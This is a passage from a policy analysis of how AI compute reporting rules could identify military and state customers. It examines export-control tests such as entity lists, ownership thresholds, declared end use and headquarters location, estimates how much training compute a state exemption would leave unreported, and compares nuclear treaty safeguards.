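Court challenges to the Pentagon's list have had mixed results. The phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 under an earlier version of the law, and the Pentagon then dropped it from the list. The Pentagon had based the listing partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. In 2025 one federal judge ruled against both the laser-sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI, and both companies appealed. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments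 about DJI but accepted that the company had received government support and that its technology had substantial military uses. DJI's policy against military use of its drones did not change the result.

Under these rulings, the Pentagon can defend a listing by showing that a company meets one of the statutory grounds and contributes to the defence industry, without showing that the company trains anything for the PLA. If a reporting rule copies the list, a match is therefore a reason to ask more questions about the customer. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because a new company takes days to register and officials may take years to notice it.

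### Ownership

An ownership test extends a list's restrictions to companies that listed parties own. The test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) covers any entity in which parties on the Entity List hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly, alone or together. A company owned 30% by one listed party and 25% by another is therefore restricted, although neither controls it alone.

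The test also applies down a chain of ownership. Suppose a company on the Entity List owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third. Both the second and third companies are restricted, even though the first has only a 25% economic interest in the third. If the first company owned 49% of the second, neither the second nor the third would be restricted on that basis.

Before the new rule, BIS guidance did not extend an owner's restrictions to a company it owned, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). The new rule applied the same 50% standard to BIS's list of military end users and to certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions. It did not use the Pentagon's list, so a subsidiary of Alibaba would not become restricted just because the Pentagon had named its parent.

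A provider needs shareholder registers for every level of the ownership chain. The law firm Steptoe points out that the rule requires suppliers to find out who owns the other party and imposes strict liability, so a supplier can break the rule through an honest mistake. Searching for names is no longer enough, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that BIS itself considered the government's free screening tool inadequate for checking ownership. A large cloud company can pay for commercial ownership data, but a small reseller may struggle to.

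The rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). Under the BIS notice, the suspension ran through November 9, 2026, and the rule would return automatically the next day unless BIS extended the suspension. The two governments could renew the deal at any time, so a provider should check the current regulations for an extension before assuming the rule is or isn't in force.

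Ownership is a poor guide to whether a company does military work. If an arms conglomerate on the Entity List owns 60% of a hotel chain, the rule covers the chain's booking software. A drone company with private shareholders passes the ownership test even if the PLA is its only customer. The test also misses ordinary state ownership. If a provincial government owns all of a computing company, the company passes because the government is not itself on the Entity List.

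The 2024 cloud proposal's beneficial-owner test counted individuals as owners, which made it hard to apply to state-owned companies. The 50% rule handles corporate owners better, but to identify state customers, a drafter would have to add governments to the owners it covers.

### Declared end use

The remaining document-based test depends on what the customer says it will do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), Part 744 of the export regulations, has separate sections for military and military-intelligence users.

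A "military end user" is a country's armed services, national guard or national police, most government intelligence or reconnaissance bodies, or anyone whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. A "military end use" means, roughly, building an item into a weapon or other military equipment, or supporting the development, production, operation or upkeep of that equipment.

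The definition therefore depends on both the customer's status and its purpose. A PLA hospital qualifies because it belongs to the armed services, even if it wants a model for reading X-rays. A private company qualifies if it works on weapons, whoever owns it. But a private company that trains a model to plan the PLA's fuel purchases is a difficult case, because the drafters had parts and machines in mind and fuel purchasing does not obviously support a particular piece of military equipment. In a compute rule, the wording "training a model for use by an armed force" would be clearer.

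A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. The group is small, but the controls on it extend beyond exports. Americans need a licence to support such a body in China, and support can include renting it computers. In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers may need a licence if they know someone will use their chips to train a model for a military-intelligence end user.

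The definition also causes difficulty for companies that do both military and civilian work. If a start-up signs a single contract for missile software, its "actions or functions" partly support a military end use. On a strict reading, that makes it a military end user even when it is working on something unrelated, such as a translation app. In 2024 BIS proposed to separate the armed services from companies that support them, but it does not appear to have finalized that rule. A reporting rule should make the same distinction, because a regulator will want to know whether a customer is part of the armed services or a supplier to them.

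### The conditions on H200 exports

The most detailed use of these definitions for AI computing is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15 that year. It lets officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, whereas they previously presumed they would refuse them.

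An exporter must certify that the chips are not for any military or military-intelligence end use or user, and that no such user will get remote access to them. It also has to submit:

- a description of the buyer's procedures for identifying its own customers
- a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent with headquarters in, China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran
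- a description of physical security at the site

If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify further promises about the models that customers train on them. The buyer and its cloud customers may not give a prohibited military user remote access to those models, and may not transfer the weights to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

Taken literally, the promise about weights would stop a Chinese lab that rents H200s from publishing its model for free download, as DeepSeek does, because publishing transfers the weights to everyone. The promise could keep some civilian models from reaching military users, but it applies only when the company that buys the chips rents them to others. A lab that buys H200s for its own use does not have to promise to keep its weights private, though the ban on military end uses still applies.

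The list of cloud customers is the most useful condition for someone drafting a reporting rule. It gives the government the names of intended users before the chips arrive, and BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read closely. Other conditions, such as a cap on exports to China at half of American sales and laboratory testing of the chips, protect American supply or check the hardware but do not help identify military customers.

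All of this information reaches the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) through private parties. The cloud customer tells the data center what it intends to do, the data center tells the exporter, and the exporter tells BIS. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but American officials can't easily visit a Chinese data center's customer. A false statement by the customer could pass through every later check.

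A more basic problem is that export controls based on declared end use penalize honesty. A company that declares one small PLA contract may lose its chips, while a company that hides much more military work keeps them. Customers have less incentive to hide military work under a reporting rule, because a customer that admits to it has to file a report but still gets its computers. Declared end use is therefore likely to work better for reporting than for export control, at least where the customer does not regard the report as a breach of secrecy.

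### Observed activity

Export law does not require a provider to inspect a customer's code, but it defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. In its guidance, BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" and lists red flags, such as an order that does not fit the customer's line of business.

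A provider could apply the same idea to compute by looking for warning signs, such as a games studio that normally rents 50 chips suddenly wanting 5,000, or a customer paying through an unrelated company. It could also search public contract notices for the customer's name, which would have revealed some of the PLA suppliers described earlier.

Usage records do not separate military from civilian training, so this test will miss many military customers. It can also flag civilian ones, such as a company that analyzes satellite pictures for crop insurers, whose data and engineers may look military. Observed activity is most useful for deciding which customers get a second round of questions, and for catching a declared weather project that has grown to the size of a frontier model.

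### Headquarters: the remote-access rule

The tests above all require some judgement about the customer's work or connections. BIS avoided most of that judgement in its rule of November 19, 2026 by basing the test on where the customer is headquartered.

The approach began with physical chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), since November 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not import the chips unless the supplier had a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian data centre.

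The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that gap. The licence requirement still applies to chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers them within a country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to or for covered customers. Customers are covered if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Officials review applications case by case.

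The word "indirect" covers resellers, and "for" covers an intermediary that rents the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. If a data center signs Chinese customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.

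The rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the covered countries. They must look even for ownership or control that would not by itself trigger the licence requirement. For example, if Chinese investors hold 40% of a company headquartered in Singapore with no parent elsewhere, the data center should discover the investors, but their shares alone do not make the company a covered customer.

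A company can also move its headquarters, as the AI company Manus did in 2025 when it relocated from China to Singapore. If such a move is genuine and no Chinese parent remains, a test based on headquarters classifies the company differently, even if its engineers and product stay the same. A provider needs evidence of where senior managers work, as well as a registration certificate.

#### Recommender systems and government users

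The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) reports that the exception does not cover generative AI.

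This exemption depends on what the customer uses the chips for, while the rest of the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. It therefore brings back some of the difficulty of checking use, which the headquarters test avoids. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 chips for its shopping recommendations and use them at night to train a language model. To detect this, the data center would have to rely on the retailer's word and on usage patterns. The exempt purpose is narrow, though, so there are fewer customers to check than under an exemption for all civilian work.

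The rule's summary and statement of purpose mention no exception for governments. A Chinese ministry fits the phrase "an entity headquartered in" China reasonably well, although other sentences refer to "companies". The wording covers a state body's branch abroad less clearly. If a Chinese public university opened a separately incorporated research institute in Thailand, the institute would be headquartered in Thailand, and the university might not count as its "ultimate parent company". Replacing "company" with "entity or government" would settle this.

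The test does not cover American agencies or allied armed forces, because none of them has its headquarters in a covered country. The rule also favours American companies. It adds a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. It exempts chips from this requirement if they are going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent and the supplier reports the transactions.

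#### How much computing is "significant"?

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

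If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as assumed throughout, 758 chips perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second, or 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, as estimated earlier | 3.3 × 10^24 | 126 days |
| EU reporting threshold | 10^25 | 382 days |
| Threshold in American reporting proposals | 10^26 | over 10 years |

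So the threshold for denying access is far below the thresholds for reporting. BIS's September 2024 reporting proposal set its cluster threshold at about 100,000 such chips, roughly 130 times as many. The lower threshold suits an access control because a few hundred chips can also run finished models for many users. If it were used for reporting, it would produce many reports about ordinary customers.

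Using newer chips doesn't get around the limit. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 333 of them fit under the limit, and their combined speed is about the same as that of the older chips it allows.

Splitting the chips between sites helps only if the sites are separate. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked" data centers that share resources and balance work as a single system. A customer could still put 700 chips in each of three unconnected centers and train three smaller models. The firm advises operators to comment on how the rule adds up capacity. It is unclear whether ten Chinese customers with 100 chips each count together. If they do, a data center might cross the threshold without having any large customer.

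### Four customers, five tests

Suppose four Chinese customers each want to rent 2,000 H100-class chips from a data center in Malaysia, and the 50% ownership rule is in force. One customer is a cloud company with widely held shares that is on the Pentagon's list but not on the Entity List. Another is a university that is one of the Seven Sons of National Defense and is on the Entity List.

| Customer | Lists | Ownership | Headquarters | Declared end use | Observed activity |
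|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Pentagon match only | No match | Covered | Civilian, but its own customers' uses vary | Large mixture of jobs |
| Start-up with one PLA contract | No match | No match | Covered | Depends on the contract | Looks like other start-ups, unless someone finds the contract notice |
| Defence-linked university | Entity List match | No shares to trace | Covered | Military and civilian research | Mixture of jobs |
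| Provincial computing center | Probably no match | State-owned, but no match | Covered | Depends on its users | Many users' jobs together |

The university is the clearest case under the lists, and restricting it is reasonable, although some of the 2,000 chips may go to civilian engineering projects. If the university owned half of a company, the ownership rule would restrict that company too. But an ordinary university with a few PLA contracts could pass both the list and ownership tests.

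The Pentagon's label for the cloud company is almost no guide to the next training run on the rented chips, because the company is itself a provider with its own customers. The Malaysian data center treats the company as a single customer. A useful reporting rule would require the company to pass on the identity of any of its customers whose run exceeded the threshold, as foreign resellers would under the 2024 proposal.

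The start-up shows why declarations need detail. Its PLA contract supports a military end use if it is for drone guidance, but probably doesn't if it is for transcribing lectures at a military academy, even though the customer is the PLA in both cases. A private vendor's average contract in the CSET data would pay for less than two days' use of 2,000 chips, so most of a long rental would have to be for something else, and the data center should ask what that is.

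A provincial computing center is the hardest customer to classify. It is a state body, so a status exemption would remove it and everyone who uses it from the reports. Yet most of its users could be local hospitals and factories, with an occasional army laboratory. If asked about its own end use, the center will give a vague answer such as "scientific computing". The provider or a regulator has to ask who uses the center, information that the H200 conditions also require.

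The headquarters test gives the same answer for all four customers, and would do so for a Chinese toy company.

### Why the headquarters test is hard to make reciprocal

The United States can treat all Chinese companies alike when denying access because it can tolerate many wrong refusals. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that computing on this scale can train and run models capable of supporting military and intelligence work, whoever rents it. If it refuses chips for a harmless toy company, the harm falls mostly on that company and on the data center that loses the business. Radar Digital reports that shares in two Malaysian infrastructure companies fell by about 20% the day after the announcement. Such losses do not defeat the rule's security purpose.

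The United States also doesn't need China's agreement. It controls the supply of the chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

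China objected at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to dealings between other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) notes that the timing was delicate because the US and Chinese presidents were due to meet within days.

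A Chinese copy of the rule would restrict American-headquartered customers that use Chinese chips, or require reports on them. Few large American AI companies rely on such chips, so the copy would do the United States little harm and give China little information. Even if both rules worked perfectly, each government would learn about the other country's companies only when they used hardware it could regulate. Neither would learn about a training run that the PLA or the Pentagon carried out on its own machines.

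The 2025 dispute over ownership rules shows what can happen when one government copies another's rule. Ten days after BIS published its 50% rule, China announced rare-earth controls with a similar 50% test for affiliates of companies on its own lists and a policy of refusing licences for foreign military users. Within about a month, both sides had agreed to suspend their measures. The near symmetry of the two rules gave each government something to trade away but no information about the other's military programs.

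A reporting standard depends on the cooperation of the people whose computing it covers. China has no reason to accept a test that identifies suspicious customers by an American list of embargoed countries, and the United States would reject a Chinese equivalent. A neutral version would have to require each country to report large training runs by organizations headquartered on its territory. This would still avoid having to separate civilian from military users, but only by covering every American defence contractor and, if "organization" includes the state, the Pentagon. If either government refused to include such organizations, the two would have to agree on a definition of "military", which BIS avoided by using the headquarters test.

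## Estimating how much compute a state exemption leaves out

The cost of a state exemption depends on how much reportable training falls under it, and no government publishes that figure. A drafter can make a rough estimate in four steps:

1. Count the AI computers that state bodies own.
2. Add the commercial machines that providers reserve for defence or intelligence customers.
3. Add the training that contractors do for the state on other machines.
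4. Compare the total with all training above the reporting threshold.

Steps 1 and 2 count computing capacity, but the rule covers how that capacity is used. A chip in a state laboratory may be used all year to simulate nuclear explosions, or may sit idle, so the analyst has to guess how much of its time goes into reportable training runs. The analyst can also easily count the same work twice. When a company trains a model on the government's computers at Lawrence Livermore, that work should be counted in step 1 and not again in step 3.

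Compute is usually counted in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to put chip sales from 2022 through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Other estimates range from 15 million to about 22 million, partly because they cover different dates and chips. The calculations below use 20 million.

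### State-owned computers

In Epoch AI's dataset of large AI computers, the private share of computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, which would leave governments and universities with about a fifth of the total. Private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.8 for public capacity.

The true public share is probably much smaller. Pilz and Rahman, who worked on the dataset, estimate that it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. They believe its distribution is broadly representative. But governments like to announce their supercomputers and companies often keep quiet about theirs, so a list built from public reports could easily overrepresent state machines.

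Data on who buys chips supports the lower figure. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Subtracting another 3% or so for SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, leaves about a fifth for everyone else. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies specializing in AI are the most important owners in this group, which also includes ordinary businesses and the US national laboratories. Since the data starts from chipmakers' revenue, that fifth should include even secret purchases by intelligence agencies.

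Nvidia made around 15% of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI" projects, its name for investments that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Epoch AI found that companies seem to own most of these projects, so the 15% figure does not measure state ownership.

Adding up named machines gives another estimate for the United States. El Capitan, the Energy Department's weapons-simulation computer at Livermore, has 44,544 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. In October 2025 the department announced two Nvidia systems for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. Each Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so the two systems would come to roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. With El Capitan, the total would be about 295,000, or 1.5% of the 20 million.

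That total leaves out older machines and anything secret. It also leaves out Mission and Vision, two supercomputers with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, plans for Los Alamos (NNSA 2026). On the other hand, the total may include some compute that companies will use, since they are investing in the Argonne systems and may share them.

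Most of this capacity is for work other than training AI on military problems. The new machines support the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. The mission began in November 2025, and Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) reported a $5 billion start to its work eight months later. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, wants an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Exempting state-owned machines by status would therefore leave a lot of open civilian research out of the reports, along with the weapons work.

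### China's state-backed centers

Estimates of China's total compute range from about 2 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies the 2 million figure. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives separate estimates by two analysts of 2.7 and 2.8 million, one from counting supply and the other from counting workloads. The supply count includes Western machines that Chinese customers rent, which explains some of the gap with the total implied by Epoch AI's figures.

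Epoch AI's newer estimates use customs records to measure which countries obtain the chips. The United States has obtained 72% of AI compute since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a report from Taiwan, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

None of these figures separates the Chinese state from Chinese companies. Epoch AI warns that its "China" category does not mean government ownership. The state-owned telecoms operators and many local governments have large computing centers, but so do private companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data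 center.

Even if ownership were known, it would be a poor guide to how much training a center does. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. The figure is rough, and demand has grown since. But a center that local officials built to attract investment may have thousands of chips and still, with weak networking and few customers, contribute almost nothing to reportable training.

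The same wording could therefore exempt very different amounts of compute in the United States and China. An exemption for "computers owned by a state body or a state-owned company" would cover a few percent of American AI compute. In China, it would also cover the telecoms operators' data centers, including the computers they rent to private labs.

### Commercial machines reserved for the state

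A classified cloud region is a group of data centers, separate from the public internet, that a commercial provider runs for customers with security clearances. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell such services to the US government but do not appear to publish how many AI chips the regions contain. The four also share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, but most of what an armed force buys from a cloud company is ordinary storage and software.

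The best public evidence is a plan Amazon announced in November 2025 to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its classified and other government regions. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so at the same ratio Amazon's plan would provide about 1.2 million, four times as many as the three Energy Department machines combined. This is an upper limit, since civilian agencies will use some of the capacity and much of it will run finished models. The world total will also be far larger by the time Amazon finishes building, because new capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

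This makes commercial regions the biggest uncertainty in the American estimate. A drafter who counted only government-owned supercomputers could miss most of the state's capacity.

Companies also give compute to the state. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing to a consortium for the program. If all $2.4 billion were compute at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, it would buy 1.2 billion chip-hours, enough for 17 runs of 10^26 operations. The real amount must be lower, because part of the sum is software. An exemption for state users would leave these credits out of reports, even though the machines are private and the work is scientific.

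Chinese procurement records offer less. The PLA's chip-time contract with Paratera, described earlier, would pay for about 2% of one such run.

### Contractors' training

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 heavily redacted pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies were to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

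If the companies had spent all $800 million on renting chips, they could have completed nearly six runs of 10^26 operations. Engineers' salaries and the cost of running the tools must have taken much of the money, so the actual number of runs could well be zero. For comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Contract notices gave a similar upper limit for China of just under four runs over two years. The estimates for both countries leave out secret contracts, and a large one could change the answer.

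| Part of the estimate | United States | China | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned AI computers | About 295,000 H100-equivalents in three named systems | Unknown share of about 2 to 2.8 million | Fair for announced American machines, poor for China |
| Reserved commercial machines | No chip count; Amazon's plan could add up to 1.2 million | One small PLA contract | Poor |
| Contractors' training for the state | At most six runs of 10^26 from the four main contracts | At most four from public notices | Good as a ceiling on public contracts, no guide to secret ones |
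| Leading private labs, for comparison | About 6.1 million H100-equivalents | No matching estimate | Fair; each lab's range is wide |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates all the compute that five American labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running models. Its middle estimates range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's compute could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between its lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

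Step 4 requires the number of operations in runs above the threshold. No public source gives this number for either country, and a government would learn it only by collecting reports.

### How the exempt share grows with the wording

An example with invented numbers shows which parts of an exemption's wording matter. Suppose reportable training in a country totals 10^28 operations in one year, or 100 units of 10^26. State bodies perform 3 units on their own machines and 2 on rented ones. Contractors perform 5 units for the state. Companies with a military contract perform 60 units of their own commercial training, and companies without one perform the remaining 30.

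The last column adds a hypothetical national project in which the state uses another 40 units of compute for training on its own machines, raising the total to 140.

| The exemption covers | Exempt units, ordinary year | Exempt share, ordinary year | Exempt share with a national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned machines only | 3 | 3% | 31% |
| Also state bodies that rent | 5 | 5% | 32% |
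| Also contractors' work for the state | 10 | 10% | 36% |
| Also everything else by firms with a military contract | 70 | 70% | 79% |

In an ordinary year, extending the exemption from the state's own machines to its contractors' military work lowers the share of compute reported by 7 percentage points. Extending it to everything those companies do lowers the share by another 60 points. A loose definition of "contractor" would leave out much more compute than exempting the ministry itself.

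The 60 units are invented, but the jump is realistic for the United States. Four of the five labs in Epoch AI's estimate signed the 2025 Pentagon contracts, and they used about 84% of the five labs' compute. Without Anthropic, whose relationship with the Pentagon has since broken down, the figure is 64%. An exemption for any firm with a military contract would remove most frontier training from the reports. The only large lab left to report might be Meta, and it too would be exempt if it signed one small contract.

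### The threshold may leave out more

A model also goes unreported if its training uses too little compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The operation count includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training on text, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. So even without an exemption, a rule with a 10^26 threshold would not have required Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, to report most of its 2026 models.

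"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, thinks the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26, perhaps three times as much. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both can be right if each company trains one or two very large models and many smaller ones.

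In that case the threshold could miss most models and still catch most of the operations. Suppose a lab trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and five with 5 × 10^25 each (these figures are also invented). A 10^26 threshold catches one model in six but 55% of the operations. That 55% is a reasonable start for a regulator estimating the total size of a country's AI effort, but a regulator who wants early warning about hacking ability could find the five missing models just as worrying as the one that is reported.

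Experiments add to the gap because a rule that counts single runs leaves out all but the very largest of them. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and the rest to run models for users. At the end of that year, the research half came to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days if a single run could use them all.

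By comparison, the 1.5% of chips in the three Energy Department machines looks small. A drafter with limited political capital would probably reveal more by lowering the threshold to the European level of 10^25 than by ending a narrow exemption for state-owned machines. Sacks objects that a 10^25 cutoff for safety rules would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded labs. That worry is reasonable for audits and safety tests, but much less so for a short report on a run that may have cost $14 million in computing. Even a 10^25 threshold might miss some models, because Anthropic said that many of its models used considerably less than 10^26 and did not say how much less.

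### Is the exempt compute the most important part?

Supporters of a rule without exemptions argue that a percentage of training is the wrong measure of what an exemption leaves out. A state might account for 3% of training, and that 3% might include the models that choose targets, break into foreign networks or analyze intercepted messages. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts list intelligence and warfighting among their purposes. A rival government would surely rather know about those models than about consumer products such as shopping assistants.

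Armed forces mostly use models that private companies have already trained, which weakens this argument. The Pentagon runs commercial frontier models on both its classified and unclassified systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that relying on one supplier had been a mistake because the leading company changes every month or even every week. This suggests that he expects to keep switching between suppliers rather than train a rival model in a government laboratory. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial labs develop the most capable models in China too.

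The government's tools can lag behind the public's. One American official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, and did not say that the underlying model was worse. Still, the account makes it seem unlikely that the military has secret AI far ahead of the market.

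A company that reports a very large training run has in effect reported the starting point for the military version, even if that version is exempt.

The changes that turn a commercial model into a military one may be too small to report even without an exemption. Suppose an army adapts a model the size of DeepSeek V3 on 10 billion tokens of military text. By the method used earlier for V3's own training, this uses about 2.2 × 10^21 operations, or 1/45,000 of the 10^26 threshold. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat whoever modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and this one would use less than a thousandth.

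Changes that use little compute can still matter a great deal. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Whatever the two sides agreed, training a model to refuse less takes little compute and would not show up in a report on the base model.

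Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the base-model argument, because it can add to a model's abilities as well as change its behaviour. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capabilities index. A defence ministry could buy or download a base model and improve it with reinforcement learning on exempt machines. The regulator would know about the base model but could badly underestimate the improved model's abilities.

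A state exemption would also give companies a reason to relabel civilian work as state work, and classified regions and national programs would make this easier. The Genesis consortium already combines private computing and state purposes for legitimate reasons, so an outsider would struggle to spot a false label. This is a good argument against exempting contractors and mixed programs, but a weaker one against exempting machines that only state employees may use, since a company can't easily move its main product onto them.

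On present evidence, states probably do not get their most capable models from exempt compute, as long as the exemption stays narrow. A national project could change that quickly. At the speed assumed earlier, El Capitan could complete 10^26 operations in about 65 days if it did nothing else, and the two Argonne systems together could do so in 12. The Argonne systems could reach the 10^27 operations that Sacks associates with leading models in under four months. As training methods improve, a smaller machine is enough each year. In the invented example, such a project raises the share of compute on the state's own machines from 3% to 31%, but a regulator whose rule exempts those machines would see no change in its reports.

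## How nuclear and chemical weapons treaties treat state and military sites

Governments have already accepted international inspection of sites they own, including some military ones, under treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets most members withdraw nuclear material from inspection for certain military uses, and it lets the United States and China choose which sites to open to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no exemption for armed forces.

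### Safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons

The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are the accounting rules and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their safeguards agreements follow the IAEA's model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

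The IAEA's model safeguards agreement applies to nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" on a state's territory or under its control anywhere. Ownership makes no difference, so a ministry's research reactor comes under the same rules as a private power station. A compute reporting rule worded this way would cover a state weather service that trains models on its own machines, which is part of case D.

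The state divides its nuclear plants into accounting zones called material balance areas, and operators measure what enters and leaves each one. Inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements, helped by cameras and seals. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for" in each zone, with limits of error. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb early enough to react. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

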